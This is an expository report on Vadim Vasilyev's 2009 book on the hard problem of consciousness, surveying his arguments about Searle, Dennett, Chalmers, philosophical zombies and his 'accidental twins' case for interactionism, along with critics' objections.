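# Vadim Vasilyev's "The Hard Problem of Consciousness" (Трудная проблема сознания, 2009)

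## The book, its author and its question

*The Hard Problem of Consciousness* (Трудная проблема сознания) is a philosophical monograph in Russian by Vadim Vasilyev, a historian of philosophy at Moscow State University. The Moscow publisher Progress-Traditsiya published it in 2009. Vasilyev addresses the question, made famous by the Australian philosopher David Chalmers in the 1990s, of why subjective experience accompanies human brain activity. He examines the answers of three leading philosophers of mind, John Searle, Daniel Dennett and Chalmers himself. He concludes that none of them succeeds and sketches his own answer, in which experience influences what people do.

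The book is 269 pages long. According to a notice from the Moscow Center for Consciousness Studies, a research unit that Vasilyev co-directs at the university, he starts with the origins of the problem and relates it to two others: the mind-body problem (how the mental and the physical are connected) and the problem of mental causation (how a thought or feeling can move a body). He then turns to Searle, Dennett, Chalmers and many other analytic philosophers, who work in a mainly English-language tradition that values explicit argument. In the last part he presents his own proposal, which he believes avoids conceptual dead ends and respects common sense.

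A long critical review by the Russian philosopher David Dubrovsky, *Субъективная реальность и мозг* ("Subjective Reality and the Brain"), gives a better idea of the book's proportions. Searle and Dennett get a chapter each, just under a hundred pages in total, and Chalmers gets chapter 4. Judging by the page numbers Dubrovsky cites, the Chalmers chapter ends at about page 190, which would leave perhaps sixty pages for Vasilyev's own solution. The book also describes Vasilyev's meetings with Dennett, Chalmers and others, and its bibliography lists more than 300 English-language sources.

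Vasilyev treats Searle and Dennett as forerunners of Chalmers. Searle insists that the felt quality of experience is real and irreducible, while Dennett explains the mind entirely by the functions its states perform. In Vasilyev's view, Chalmers tried to combine what was right in both. Vasilyev follows these attempts from Chalmers's early manuscripts, where felt qualities are "nothing other than information" carried by patterns in the brain, to *The Conscious Mind* (1996). He ranks that book among the most significant philosophical works of recent decades, but also calls it a labyrinth for any interpreter, saying it has enough ideas for several theories and that Chalmers wavers between them. Dubrovsky finds the praise hard to reconcile with the criticism. He has a point, though a book can matter for the problem it poses even if its solution fails.

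Dmytro Sepetyi's *Can the Chinese Robot Think?* (2017) presents one of Vasilyev's arguments about Searle in English. Searle imagined a man in a closed room who knows no Chinese but answers Chinese questions correctly by following a rulebook for combining the characters. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding, since the man understands nothing. Vasilyev objects that a rulebook cannot contain the answers to some questions in advance. Suppose the questioner has put a Coca-Cola can on the table and asks what is there. The rules would have to tell the man to look, and once he has looked and written the prescribed character, he will start to guess what it means. Sepetyi replies that a computer with a camera receives only strings of numbers, which would mean no more to the man than the characters do. That seems right about the man, but Sepetyi admits that it does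 not settle whether a whole robot, cameras included, might understand, and he offers a separate argument on that question.

Vasilyev came to these debates from the history of philosophy. According to Beavitt's *Vasiliev's 'Consciousness and Things'* (2023), he defended a thesis on Kant's deduction of the categories in 1995 and another on eighteenth-century doctrines of the soul in 2002, and wrote books on both subjects. Evgeny Loginov, who compiled Vasilyev, Olson and colleagues' *Discussion. Local Natural Supervenience and Causation* (2021), attributes the change of direction to Vasilyev's teacher Alexander Gryaznov, a historian of modern philosophy who had taken up analytic philosophy in the early 1980s and who introduced Vasilyev to *The Conscious Mind*.

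Vasilyev had little local tradition to join. Materialism was part of the USSR's official ideology, and Loginov names only a few people whose work did not fit the approved version. Anatoly Mickevich, writing as A. Dneprov, published a story in 1961 that closely resembles Searle's later Chinese room. Dubrovsky began developing a theory of consciousness as information in the early 1970s. In a review of a book by Nina Yulina, *Сознание в контексте* (2014) ("Consciousness in Context"), Vasilyev credits her more than anyone else with introducing Russian readers to the analytic philosophy of mind. Even then, he wrote, the field was struggling to take root in Russia, with no official standing as a speciality and no university departments, although Moscow State University had opened a master's programme. The university's philosophers were also building institutions, including the Moscow Center for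 Consciousness Studies, which brings philosophers together with neuroscientists and cognitive scientists. In November 2009, the year the book was published, the philosophy faculty held an international conference on philosophy of mind in Gryaznov's memory.

In the same year Vasilyev published an English article, *"The Hard Problem of Consciousness" and Two Arguments for Interactionism*, in the journal *Faith and Philosophy*. This report relies mainly on that article and his later papers for his arguments. For the book itself, it relies on the Center's notice and on critics who quote the book with page numbers. The article and the book may differ in some details. Beavitt describes the article as a condensed version of the main arguments of Vasilyev's next book on consciousness, from 2014.

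### Easy problems and the hard one

Chalmers presented his distinction in 1994, at a conference on the science of consciousness at the University of Arizona. The "easy" problems concern mechanisms, such as how the brain discriminates between stimuli, controls behaviour or produces a verbal report. One easy problem is how a thirsty person's brain registers a shortage of water, picks out a glass and guides the hand to it. It may take decades to solve, but scientists know what kind of explanation they are looking for. The hard problem is why thirst feels like anything. One can describe all the signals between the throat, the brain and the hand without explaining why a dry, nagging sensation comes with them.

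Dubrovsky sees little new in this except the words. The physiologist Ivan Pavlov had already asked how the matter of the brain produces a subjective phenomenon, and Soviet philosophers discussed the question at length in the 1960s and 1970s. Vasilyev himself finds versions of it in Searle, Galen Strawson, William James and Descartes, yet calls Chalmers its discoverer. Dubrovsky seems right that the problem predates Chalmers, though this doesn't affect the problem itself. His more interesting objection is that the line between easy and hard problems is largely conventional, because any deep enough study of behaviour will have to address the role of experience. Vasilyev's own conclusion gives this some support, because if felt thirst helps to move the hand, a full explanation of the movement must include the feeling.

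The full question, which Vasilyev takes from Chalmers, is why and how brain activity gives rise to consciousness. He sets the "how" aside at first and rephrases the "why", which he considers the deepest part, in more neutral terms: "Why is brain activity accompanied by subjective experience?" This wording leaves open whether the brain produces experience, which "gives rise to" assumes. Setting aside the "how", which calls for a mechanism, also lets him answer the "why" by saying what the brain needs experience for. His answer is that without subjective experience the brain could not produce the behaviour that people ordinarily show.

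This may not be enough. An engine cannot run without oil, but that does not explain how the oil got there. Vasilyev returns to the "how" at the end of the article, more tentatively. He also distinguishes the question of why there is any experience at all from the question of why thirst feels the way it does and not like an itch. The American philosophers Ned Block and Joseph Levine see no difference between the gaps in explanation that the two questions leave. Vasilyev thinks there is one, and that only the first question is within reach for now.

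Vasilyev believed that by 2009 most analytic philosophers had come to think that the hard problem looked philosophical but that conceptual analysis could hardly solve it, and that a solution, if one came at all, would come from neuroscience. He offered little evidence for this consensus beyond philosophers' preoccupation with experimental data, and he reported in a footnote that Chalmers thought it better to avoid such sociological remarks. He considered Chalmers and pessimists like Colin McGinn to be outside the mainstream.

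Vasilyev calls the consensus strange because he thinks a promising philosophical explanation is already available, so his rejection of the consensus is only as good as that explanation. The article also raises a point that does not depend on his own explanation. Experiments can show that certain experiences correlate with certain brain processes, but the main parties to the dispute already accept this. They disagree about what the correlation amounts to, and it is hard to see how finding more correlations would settle the disagreement.

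### The vocabulary, with a glass of water

Philosophers call the felt side of mental states, such as how thirst feels or how red looks, *qualia* or phenomenal states. *Physicalism* is the view that everything is physical or wholly fixed by the physical. In his 2014 review Vasilyev distinguishes three forms of it. Applied to thirst, they are the views that the felt quality does not exist (eliminativism), that it is identical to some brain process (the identity theory), and that it follows logically from the physical facts. *Dualism* is the view that felt thirst is something in addition to the brain process. Someone who thinks the brain produces nonphysical states, or has nonphysical properties, is a dualist even without believing in a soul.

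Dualists disagree about what the feeling does. According to *epiphenomenalism*, the brain process causes both the feeling of thirst and the movement of the hand, and the feeling has no physical effects. On this view, people think the feeling moves the hand only because they cannot observe the real causes, which are in their neurons. According to *interactionism*, the feeling is distinct from the brain process and helps cause the movement.

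Interactionism fits common sense, since people normally say that they took the glass because they were thirsty. But it seems to conflict with *causal closure*, which Vasilyev defines as the principle that every physical event has an immediate physical cause. The arm moves because muscles contract, the muscles contract because of signals in nerves, and so on back. If a physical cause is enough at each step, the feeling of thirst seems to play no part in the movement. Many philosophers regard causal closure as a foundation of modern physics, and Vasilyev thinks interactionism is unpopular because people fear violating it.

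The last term, *supervenience*, means a kind of dependence. Thirst supervenes on a brain state if that brain state cannot occur without the thirst. Vasilyev corrects Yulina for reversing the definition to mean that thirst cannot occur without that particular brain state.

One distinction is between local and global supervenience. If experience supervenes locally, anyone with an exact copy of the thirsty person's brain feels exactly the same thirst, wherever the copy is and whatever its past. If it supervenes globally, the same thirst is guaranteed only in a copy of the entire physical world. Global supervenience can hold where local supervenience fails, in which case two people with identical brains might feel different things, provided that something else in the physical world differed too.

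The other distinction concerns the strength of "cannot". With logical supervenience, a copy of the brain without the thirst would be a contradiction, like a triangle with four sides. Natural supervenience is weaker. The laws of nature in our world rule such a copy out, but one can conceive of it without contradiction. In the 2021 discussion Vasilyev accepts Chalmers's case against logical supervenience, which uses imaginary creatures called zombies, physically like us but without experience. He goes further than Chalmers by also denying local natural supervenience, using an argument about physical twins with different pasts. This position is unusual. He cites Chalmers, Searle, McGinn and Jaegwon Kim, a leading theorist of supervenience, as accepting local natural supervenience, and remarks that people rarely explain why they accept it.

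### Three ways in which the brain might need experience

If the brain could not work as it does without experience, there should be some explanation of why not. In the article, Vasilyev sees three possibilities.

In *The Conscious Mind*, Chalmers explored the possibility that experience underlies matter. He used Bertrand Russell's idea that physics describes only how things relate to one another, and that relations need something that stands in them. Qualia might fill that role. Felt thirst, or some simpler relative of it, would then be part of what the brain process is made of, and the process could not exist without it. Dubrovsky quotes a passage from Vasilyev's book that presents this as the missing idea that finally allowed Chalmers to answer the hard problem. Vasilyev does not accept the answer. In the article he calls the underlying picture bizarre and short of arguments, because it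 is unclear why physical properties need a basis and nobody has proved that physical reality is only a web of relations. He adds that almost no major philosopher likes the solution, but this is a weak objection, since the same is true of interactionism. His objections show only that the idea lacks support, and at the end of the article he returns to a modified version of it.

The identity theory, which goes back to U. T. Place, Herbert Feigl and J. J. C. Smart in the 1950s, holds that experience is brain activity. On this view, the brain trivially needs experience. It cannot do without felt thirst, for example, because felt thirst is part of its activity. Vasilyev rejects the theory, partly because he thinks nobody could ever verify it.

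Experience might instead act on the brain. This view is called interactionism, and Vasilyev ends up favouring a version in which experiences emerge from brain activity and then influence it. He hopes to show that this version is compatible with causal closure.

Epiphenomenalism has no place among the three, since an epiphenomenalist thinks that the hand would reach for the glass even without any feeling of thirst. Vasilyev therefore has to refute it separately, and he spends most of the article doing so. Once he has set the identity theory aside, he treats epiphenomenalism as the only serious rival left. This is rather quick, because by his own later classification the identity theory is just one form of physicalism. Someone who agrees with Dennett that there are no qualia, or who thinks that the physical facts logically settle what everyone feels, has been given no reason to choose between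 epiphenomenalism and interactionism. Vasilyev needs other arguments against these physicalists, and he takes the main ones from Chalmers.

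## Zombies, Mary and the two clocks: the case against physicalism

Chalmers's zombies match us in every physical detail. When a zombie's body needs water, it reaches for a glass and says it is thirsty, but it feels nothing. Chalmers argues from this that the physical facts do not determine what anyone feels.

The name comes from the British philosopher Robert Kirk. According to Anokhin, Besedin and colleagues' *Zombies* (2024), a collection of short essays by 20 Russian-speaking researchers, Kirk was teaching first-year students Gilbert Ryle's view that the mind is only behaviour and dispositions to behave. One student asked whether zombies really existed. Kirk thinks she meant the voodoo kind, but the word stuck. In 1974 he wrote that it was hard to reconcile any reasonable materialism with the logical possibility of zombies. He later changed his mind, and Chalmers became the argument's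 main defender.

Alexander Gusev, one of the contributors, gives its simplest version:

1. Zombies are conceivable.
2. If zombies are conceivable, they are metaphysically possible.
3. If zombies are metaphysically possible, physicalism is false.
4. Therefore physicalism is false.

To conceive of a zombie is to describe one without contradiction, and Chalmers requires that the description remain free of contradiction for an ideal reasoner who has thought it through completely. We don't have to be able to picture a zombie, just as we can reason consistently about a thousand-sided figure that nobody can picture. "Metaphysically possible" means that things could have been that way under some laws of nature, even if not under ours. The third step follows from the physicalist belief that the physical facts fix everything. If they do, any world physically identical to ours contains the same experiences,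 so one possible zombie world is a counterexample. If the argument works, experience is something in addition to the physical, though it might still have no effect on what people do.

Physicalists most often deny that whatever is conceivable is possible. Before modern chemistry, one could conceive of water that was not H2O, yet if water is H2O, no such water could exist. Brain processes without pain may likewise be conceivable but impossible. Chalmers designed a later version of the argument to meet this reply, and Anton Kuznetsov sets it out in the collection. It depends on two ways of applying a word to other possible worlds. "Water" can stand for whatever clear, colourless liquid fills the rivers there (the word's primary intension) or only for H2O (its secondary intension). A world whose rivers contain some other liquid is possible, so people who conceived of water without H2O conceived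 of something possible but described it wrongly. Chalmers thinks nobody can make this mistake about pain, because whatever feels like pain is pain.

He allows that we might misdescribe the physical side. If physics describes only what matter does, a zombie world could match ours in its physics but differ in the inner nature of its matter. The later version of the argument therefore concludes only that either physicalism is false or experience (or something close to it) underlies matter, as Chalmers had suggested in 1996.

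### Twenty answers about zombies

The collection appeared in the philosophical magazine *Date Palm Compote* (Финиковый компот) for the tenth anniversary of Vasilyev's next book, *Consciousness and Things*. Its introduction refers readers to *The Hard Problem of Consciousness* for more on Chalmers's position. The editors asked every contributor whether they could conceive of a zombie, whether it followed that zombies were possible, and what that would mean for physicalism.

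The neuroscientist Konstantin Anokhin can picture a zombie walking and talking but thinks the picture leaves too much out. He recalls the doubles in the Strugatsky brothers' novel *Monday Begins on Saturday*, which the staff of a magical research institute create to do their dull work. The doubles seem perfect, but sooner or later they give themselves away. Anokhin argues that the more one knows about the role of consciousness in behaviour, the clearer it becomes that a zombie would give itself away too. If he is right, zombies could not exist under our laws of nature. To refute Chalmers, however, he would need to show that the idea of a zombie is contradictory, and it is less clear that he has done so.

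Dmitry Volkov has a better objection. If you imagine a zombie from the outside, you imagine a person behaving normally, and nothing in the image shows that experience is missing. If you try to imagine being one, you are already having an experience. The only remaining reason to think zombies are conceivable is that the idea seems to contain no contradiction, and Volkov suspects that people find none because they already think of qualia as simple and nonphysical. Someone who starts from a different theory of consciousness may be unable to remove the experience while leaving everything else in place.

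Gusev argues that if zombies are conceivable and causal closure holds, then experiences cannot cause anything physical. But he is more confident that thirst makes people go to the kitchen for water than he is of any claim about what an ideal reasoner could conceive, so he rejects the conceivability of zombies. This way of arguing comes from the English philosopher G. E. Moore, who answered doubts about the external world by holding up his hands as proof that it exists.

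Gusev also uses Keith Frankish's idea of the anti-zombie, a purely physical copy of a person that is fully conscious. Its description seems as free of contradiction as a zombie's, but zombies and anti-zombies cannot both be possible. If the physical facts are enough for experience in the anti-zombie, they are also enough in the zombie, its physical twin. This is a serious problem for anyone who treats an apparent lack of contradiction as proof of possibility.

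Konstantin Morozov grants that zombies are conceivable but thinks the idea may hide a contradiction that nobody has noticed. He compares it to blue grass, which might have seemed possible until botanists learned that grass needs green chlorophyll to photosynthesise. The example is weak, because blue grass conflicts only with the laws of nature, and Chalmers can accept that zombies do too. Konstantin Frolov gives a stronger example. Someone who does not know the digits of pi can conceive of a run of nines beginning at decimal place 123,456,789, and even of a genius who inspects the digits and finds them there. But if the digits are not all nines, they could not have been, however easily one conceives of it. Chalmers can reply that an ideal reasoner would calculate the digits, but it is hard to see how the rest of us could know that such a reasoner would find no contradiction in zombies.

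Morozov thinks the argument still counts against the classical identity theory and the stronger forms of illusionism, the view that felt qualities are an illusion. He thinks that if one of these theories were true, trying to conceive of a zombie would lead to an obvious contradiction. The argument leaves open a form of physicalism that accepts irreducible qualia, though he admits that many people would not call it physicalism.

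Artem Besedin answers yes to the first two questions and sees no trouble for physicalism, because illusionists like him believe that we are the zombies. He thinks our states seem in introspection to have a felt quality but may not have one, just as things look red to us although redness is not a property of them. His answer shows that Gusev's four steps need a further premise, that people in our world have felt experiences. Evgeny Loginov counts Vasilyev among the philosophers who want to defend this premise by arguing that introspection gives direct access to experience, a kind of access that critics say looks like magic.

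Vasilyev's own essay starts with an electric kettle, which we can presumably conceive of as feeling nothing. He argues that if we gradually changed its shape, material and moving parts until it looked and worked exactly like a person, at no stage would we find a reason to say we could no longer conceive of it without feelings. Daniel Stoljar, an Australian philosopher, has suggested that some unknown fact about the body might rule such zombies out. Vasilyev compares this unknown fact to Bertrand Russell's teapot orbiting the Sun, which is hard to disprove but which nobody has reason to believe in.

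The kettle example shows how naturally we think of zombies, but imagining a series of small changes is a poor way to find out what is possible. We could imagine turning a stone into a frog by equally small changes, and someone who knew no biology might never have to think of it as alive at any stage.

Vasilyev concludes that zombies are logically possible because they are clearly conceivable, but he doubts that they are naturally possible. If they were, natural causes could remove all his experiences without changing his behaviour. Unless brain processes and experiences are each sufficient to cause behaviour, this would make epiphenomenalism true, and Vasilyev thinks it is probably false. So zombies exist only in possible worlds with different laws of nature.

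He also draws a more modest conclusion than Chalmers. The logical possibility of zombies means that physicalism *may* be false, just as the conceivability of experiences without a body means that we may have souls. To show that physicalism *is* false, he says, one must also refute the claim that experiences and brain processes are identical. This may be why another contributor, Ermogen Grill, cites Vasilyev's 2014 book as an example of rejecting the zombie argument. It is probably more accurate to say that Vasilyev keeps the argument but thinks it cannot refute physicalism by itself.

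### Mary and the tomato

In the 1980s the Australian philosopher Frank Jackson argued against physicalism with a thought experiment about Mary, a brilliant scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. From books and a black-and-white screen she has learned every physical fact about colour vision, including what happens in the eye and brain when someone looks at a ripe tomato. One day she leaves the room and sees one. Jackson thought it obvious that she would learn something new, namely what it is like to see red. Since she already knew all the physical facts, he concluded that some facts are not physical and that physicalism is therefore false.

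Most physicalists agree that Mary gains something but deny that it is knowledge of a new fact. Some say she gains only abilities, such as recognising red by sight or imagining it. Others say she gains a new concept of a brain state that she already knew under its scientific description. Gusev explains this second reply by comparing such concepts to proper names. A name can refer to a person without describing her, and Mary's new concept might pick out a state of her brain through a causal link without revealing what that state is. Dualists think that experience does reveal its own nature, so that anyone who has felt pain knows what is essential to it. According to Gusev, the zombie argument depends on the same gap between experiential and scientific concepts. If the physicalist is right about these concepts, both arguments fail. Jackson, who devised the Mary argument, later became a physicalist.

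Mary's case does have one advantage over the zombie argument, which is that Jackson needed only the experience of one colour. Artem Yashin points out that to conceive of a zombie one must remove a person's entire inner life. He doubts that anyone can cleanly separate what it is like to act from what acting involves, even if the separation looks easy with pain or the colour red.

It is unclear how many people share the intuition behind such arguments. Maxim Gorbachev cites a 2022 study by Gregory, Hendrickx and Turner as evidence that people untrained in philosophy commonly believe in an irreducible felt side of experience, and a 2021 study by Díaz as evidence that they do not.

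### Two clocks

In his 2009 article Vasilyev writes that he is "quite convinced" by the criticism of the identity theory, and he singles out the objections of Saul Kripke, Chalmers and Michael McKinsey. Kripke started from the premise that a true identity holds in every possible world, so if pain is a certain brain process, that process can't occur without pain in any possible world. The possibility of zombies would then be enough to refute the identity theory, so it is odd that Vasilyev asks for a separate refutation in 2024. He may regard logical possibility as weaker than the kind Kripke had in mind, though he doesn't say so in the essay.

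Vasilyev calls these objections semantic and adds a different kind of objection, that nobody could ever verify the identity theory. Astronomers can verify that the Morning Star is the Evening Star by tracking the planet from one position to the other. But observation can establish only that pain correlates with a brain process, and most identity theorists claim more than a correlation. Vasilyev says we should reject factual claims that cannot be verified.

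The usual reply is that we accept identities because of what they explain. If pain is a brain process, it is no mystery that the two always occur together, just as it is no mystery that water is always found with H2O. Vasilyev answers that an inference to the best explanation makes sense only where we could check the result. Suppose two clocks of different construction, in different parts of the world, keep exactly the same time, and we have no idea how. We could "explain" the agreement by saying that they are really one clock. Nobody would accept this, he says, because we cannot verify it or even imagine what it would mean, except figuratively. In the 2024 essay, his example is the theory that he is secretly identical to his family's kettle. He thinks identifying the mind with the brain has the same problem.

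These examples help him less than they seem to. Our best reason for rejecting the one-clock theory is that a single clock cannot hang in Moscow and Sydney at the same time, not that the theory can't be tested. Nobody has comparable evidence that pain and the brain process are distinct, unless Kripke and Chalmers have supplied it, in which case his argument depends on theirs and not on the clocks. The agreement between ordinary clocks also has better explanations than identity, such as a shared radio signal. When Leibniz compared the soul and the body to two clocks in the 1690s, he considered three explanations, none of which requires the clocks to be identical: they influence each other, someone keeps adjusting them, or their maker built them to agree.

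Scientists also don't always demand as much as Vasilyev does. In the 2024 collection, Georgii Cherkasov describes Ned Block and Robert Stalnaker's argument that the facts about H2O molecules do not logically imply that water is boiling until one adds principles connecting the language of microphysics to everyday language. People accept the molecular explanation anyway. Vasilyev could reply that a chemist can at least take a sample of water and look for anything besides H2O, whereas a dualist and an identity theorist expect to find exactly the same things in a brain. That would be a fair point, but if no observation can show that pain is the brain process, none can show that it is something else. The 2024 essay suggests how he might break the tie. The logical possibility of zombies brings out an apparent difference between experience and the physical, and if nobody can verify that the difference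 is only apparent, we should take it as real.

All this relies on the verification principle, which the logical positivists of the 1920s and 1930s used to dismiss much of metaphysics as meaningless. Critics soon complained that the principle could not itself be verified. Karl Popper objected that it would also exclude the laws of nature, because no finite number of observations verifies a claim about all cases. Alonzo Church showed that A. J. Ayer's careful formulation counted practically any statement as meaningful. Vasilyev replies in a footnote that the principle seems to fail for some abstract propositions, but as far as he knows nobody has shown that it fails for factual claims, and the identity theory is a factual claim. In 2024 he repeats that Popper and Church did not discredit the principle.

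Restricting the principle to factual claims deals with the first complaint, since the principle is not a factual claim. Popper's objection is harder to avoid, because laws of nature are factual claims, and nobody can check every piece of copper to verify that all copper conducts electricity. If "verify" means only "find good evidence for", the law passes the test, but then an identity theorist can say that the observed correlations and the theory's simplicity are good evidence too. Vasilyev needs a standard of verification that admits the laws of physics and excludes the identity theory, and the footnote does not provide one.

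In the 2024 essay Vasilyev admits another weakness. He infers that verification is impossible from our inability to conceive of any way to do it, and he agrees that such inferences are not valid in general. For example, a person who has never seen violet might be unable to imagine any colours beyond those she knows. If she concluded that there were none, seeing a violet kettle would prove her wrong. Vasilyev thinks such inferences are usually good enough in particular cases, so he claims only that physicalism is very probably false.

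## Other minds and physical twins: the case that experience affects behaviour

Even if physicalism is false, epiphenomenalism might be true, in which case feeling thirsty would have no effect on behaviour. In the 2009 article Vasilyev goes through the usual objections to this view, concludes that an epiphenomenalist can answer them all, and adds two of his own. He calls the one about other minds only relatively new. He hopes the other, about people with identical brains and different pasts, is conclusive. According to Dmitry Volkov's doctoral dissertation (2017), Vasilyev worked it out in 2004 while thinking about Chalmers's *The Conscious Mind*.

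### Why the usual objections fail

Vasilyev argues that common sense is not enough to show that experience affects behaviour, because in everyday life we observe only that thirst and drinking go together, not that thirst causes drinking.

Another objection is that if experience had no effects, natural selection could not have favoured it, so it should never have evolved. Vasilyev answers that a mutation can produce a useful trait and a neutral one together. For example, haemoglobin carries oxygen and also makes blood red, but the colour need not be useful. Experience might likewise be a side effect of a useful trait.

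This may dismiss the evolutionary objection too quickly. William James, who made the objection famous, also noticed that pain usually goes with what harms us and pleasure with what helps us. If feelings had no effects, burns might just as well have felt pleasant. The side-effect theory explains how feelings could exist without affecting anything, but not why they fit our needs so well.

The third objection is that if pain has no effects, it does not cause people to say or think that they are in pain, so it is unclear how they could know that they are. Vasilyev accepts Chalmers's answer that this assumes we can know only what affects us. Perhaps we know our experiences directly, just by having them. Robert Kirk tried to refute this by imagining a zombie with pictures on the soles of his feet that exactly matched Kirk's visual experiences. The zombie would have no intimate knowledge of the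 pictures, and Kirk thought that we would know experiences without effects no better. Vasilyev rejects the comparison because an experience, unlike a picture on someone's foot, already involves a relation to a subject.

Vasilyev doesn't expect experiments to help much either. The American neuroscientist Benjamin Libet found that the brain activity leading up to a movement began before the moment people said they had decided to move, which fits well with epiphenomenalism.

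### Other minds

I burn my hand, feel pain and pull the hand away. When I see you burn your hand and pull it away, I conclude that you feel pain too. Vasilyev argues that an epiphenomenalist cannot justify this conclusion. If pain has no effect on behaviour, your hand would have moved just as fast without it, so your behaviour is no evidence that you felt anything.

An epiphenomenalist can reply that the same brain activity produces both the movement and the pain. Someone who felt no pain would then lack that brain activity and would behave differently. Vasilyev asks how anyone could know that it is the same activity. He rules out an appeal to neuroscience, because the question is whether epiphenomenalism fits common sense, and people believed in other minds long before they knew anything about neurons. The only remaining ground is simplicity, since a world in which similar behaviour always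 comes with experience is more uniform than one in which I have experiences and everyone else is a zombie.

Vasilyev thinks that if experiences do nothing, simplicity favours the hypothesis that I alone am conscious. I don't need other people's experiences to explain anything, so believing in them is "a waste of ontological material". I could still predict what other people will do by treating them as we treat a chess computer, which we describe as wanting to take a bishop without believing that it wants anything. Epiphenomenalism would thus lead me to conclude that everyone else is a zombie, which contradicts common sense.

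But simplicity also depends on the laws, not only on the number of minds. Someone who cuts open one apple and finds seeds will expect seeds in the rest of the crate, even though the world would contain fewer seeds if the other apples had none. Similarly, a law that a certain kind of brain activity always produces pain is simpler than a law that it produces pain only in me.

An interactionist must also assume some uniformity between people. Even if pain makes *my* hand move, something painless might move yours. Vasilyev's own next argument starts from the premise that identical events can have different causes. At most, the argument from other minds shows that epiphenomenalism conflicts with common sense, which will not worry someone who already thinks common sense is wrong about why hands move.

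### Twins with different pasts

Critics often call Vasilyev's main argument the causal trajectories argument, while he prefers "accidental twins". The argument concerns what is naturally possible, not just logically possible. It goes as follows:

1. Identical events can have different causes. (2009. You can break a cup in the same way with either hand.)
2. The state of a brain is a large collection of events, so a brain could reach exactly the same state by different routes. (2009.)
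3. People's memories tend to reflect their pasts. (2009. The 2021 version specifies episodic memories, which are images of past events.)
4. Two people with identical brains and different pasts could therefore have different memories. (The 2009 article speaks of one person who could have had another past. The version with twins is from 2021, though doubles already appear in the 2009 book.)
5. Memories shape desires, and behaviour tends to match desires. (2009.)
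6. Such twins would therefore probably behave differently. Since their brains are the same, the difference must come from their experiences, so experiences affect behaviour. (2009, again with one person in place of the twins.)

In 2009 the example for step 5 was a person who wants water and so picks up a glass of water and not wine. In 2021 the drinks were juice and Coke. To illustrate the whole argument, suppose that Anna spent her childhood summers drinking apple juice in her grandmother's kitchen, while Vera spent hers drinking cola at her father's kiosk. By an enormous coincidence, their bodies are atom-for-atom identical at noon today. Someone offers each of them a glass of juice and a glass of cola. If their memories reflect their pasts, Anna remembers the kitchen and wants juice, and Vera remembers the kiosk and wants cola. Each takes the drink she wants. Someone who knew everything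 about the physical state of their brains at noon could not have predicted which drink each would take.

An epiphenomenalist might say that Anna and Vera want different drinks but reach for the same one. In the 2021 discussion with colleagues, Vasilyev answers by imagining trillions of such twins, with different pasts and all sorts of desires. If they all reach for the juice, many of them reach for something they don't want. We are no different from these twins, so it would be something like a miracle that *our* behaviour usually matches our desires.

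This is a good answer if Vasilyev can establish step 4, but an epiphenomenalist has no reason to accept that step. She thinks the brain produces experience, and she will naturally add that identical brains produce identical memories and desires. Anna and Vera would then have the same memory, whether of the kitchen, the kiosk or something else, and they would reach for the same glass because they wanted the same drink.

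The 2009 article answers two objections from colleagues. One draws on thought experiments like those of the American philosopher Hilary Putnam, who imagined a planet where the liquid that looks and tastes like water has a different chemical composition. Someone who grew up there would have a different past from her double on Earth, but her memories might feel the same. Vasilyev agrees that this is possible, but his argument requires only that *some* different pasts feel different.

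The British philosopher Richard Swinburne worried that if memories depend on the past as well as on the present brain, the past seems to act on the present across a gap in time. Vasilyev replies that not all dependence is causal, and that memories might depend on present physical facts outside the brain. He also asks why philosophers are so sure that the same brain must come with the same experience, when most of them no longer believe that the same experience must come with the same brain.

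### Possible separately, possible together

Eric Olson, a philosopher known for his work on personal identity, has no doubt that the premises are true, but in his contribution to the 2021 discussion he argues that step 4 does not follow from them. It may be possible that it will rain in Moscow tomorrow and also possible that it will stay dry, but it can't do both. Likewise, it may be possible for two people with different pasts to have identical brains, and possible for two such people to have different memories, without it being possible for them to have identical brains and different memories at once.

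The argument is still invalid if different pasts are only *likely* to produce different memories. Different pasts are also likely to produce physically different people, yet nobody concludes that two people could be physically identical and physically different at once. The argument would be valid if different pasts *had* to produce different memories, but Olson sees no reason to believe this, since a coincidence that made two brains alike could presumably make their memories alike too.

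Daniel Stoljar asks whether the people with different memories in step 3 are physical duplicates. If they are, the premise contradicts local supervenience (the thesis that the same brain state always comes with the same experiences), so nobody who accepts that thesis will grant it. If they are not, the premise doesn't apply to physical twins. Stoljar compares a red sphere, a red pyramid and a blue pyramid. The two red objects show that things of the same shade can differ in shape, and the sphere and the blue pyramid show that things of different shapes can differ in colour. But it doesn't follow that two things of exactly the same shade of red can differ in colour.

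In reply to Olson, Vasilyev says that two possibilities can be combined unless one excludes the other, and that he has already argued that neither does here. Identical brains would exclude different memories if memories were brain states, as the identity theory holds, but he thinks he doesn't have to refute that theory first. If every morning we see a plump man enter the building across the road and a slim man leave a little later, and every evening the slim man returns and the plump man leaves, we conclude that two men are working in shifts. It could be one man in disguise, but we don't need to rule that out before drawing our conclusion. Vasilyev replies to Stoljar that only the conclusion of the argument, not its premise, specifies whether the people are duplicates.

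These replies shift the burden of proof but don't answer the objection. Vasilyev has shown at most that identical brains could have different memories without contradiction. Chalmers would agree, but he still accepts local natural supervenience because he thinks the laws of nature rule such a case out.

Suppose two bottles contain the same amount of the same gas, with the same volume and temperature, but one has just warmed up to that temperature and the other has cooled down to it. By the laws of nature, their pressures must be equal, because the amount, volume and temperature fix the pressure. This is true even though gases with different histories often have different pressures, and we can suppose without contradiction that these two do. A defender of local supervenience thinks the brain fixes memory in the same way, and Vasilyev's premises give no reason to doubt this.

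The reply to Stoljar has a similar problem. If the premise leaves open whether the people are duplicates, it is true simply because ordinary people, whose brains differ, have different memories. Vasilyev might do better to treat it as a rule of thumb that people with different pasts usually have different memories, and infer that the twins probably do too. But we give up a rule of thumb when we know something relevant about the particular case. Most birds fly, but we don't expect a penguin to. We know that the twins' brains are identical, and the question is whether this makes their memories identical. The story of the two men doesn't help either, because there we have seen a plump man and a slim one, while nobody has ever seen identical brains with different memories.

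In 2009 Vasilyev wrote that the only way to criticise his argument was to attack its premises, and that the burden of proof was on anyone who tried, since everyone accepts them. Olson and Stoljar accept the premises, on a natural reading, but deny that the conclusion follows.

### Where memories are kept

Colin McGinn points out that memories don't always match the past. Someone may seem to remember playing tennis yesterday because she did, because she played the day before, because she dreamt it or because someone drugged her. McGinn thinks the impression is the same in all these cases because her brain is in a similar state. Vasilyev replies that McGinn is assuming what he has to prove, that the drug could produce the same impression only by producing the same brain state. Vasilyev's objection is fair if the tennis example is supposed to prove local supervenience. But McGinn needs only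 to show that memories could tend to reflect the past even if local supervenience were true, and the example does show that. McGinn also finds it incredible that identical brains could hold memories of a life in Moscow and of a life in London.

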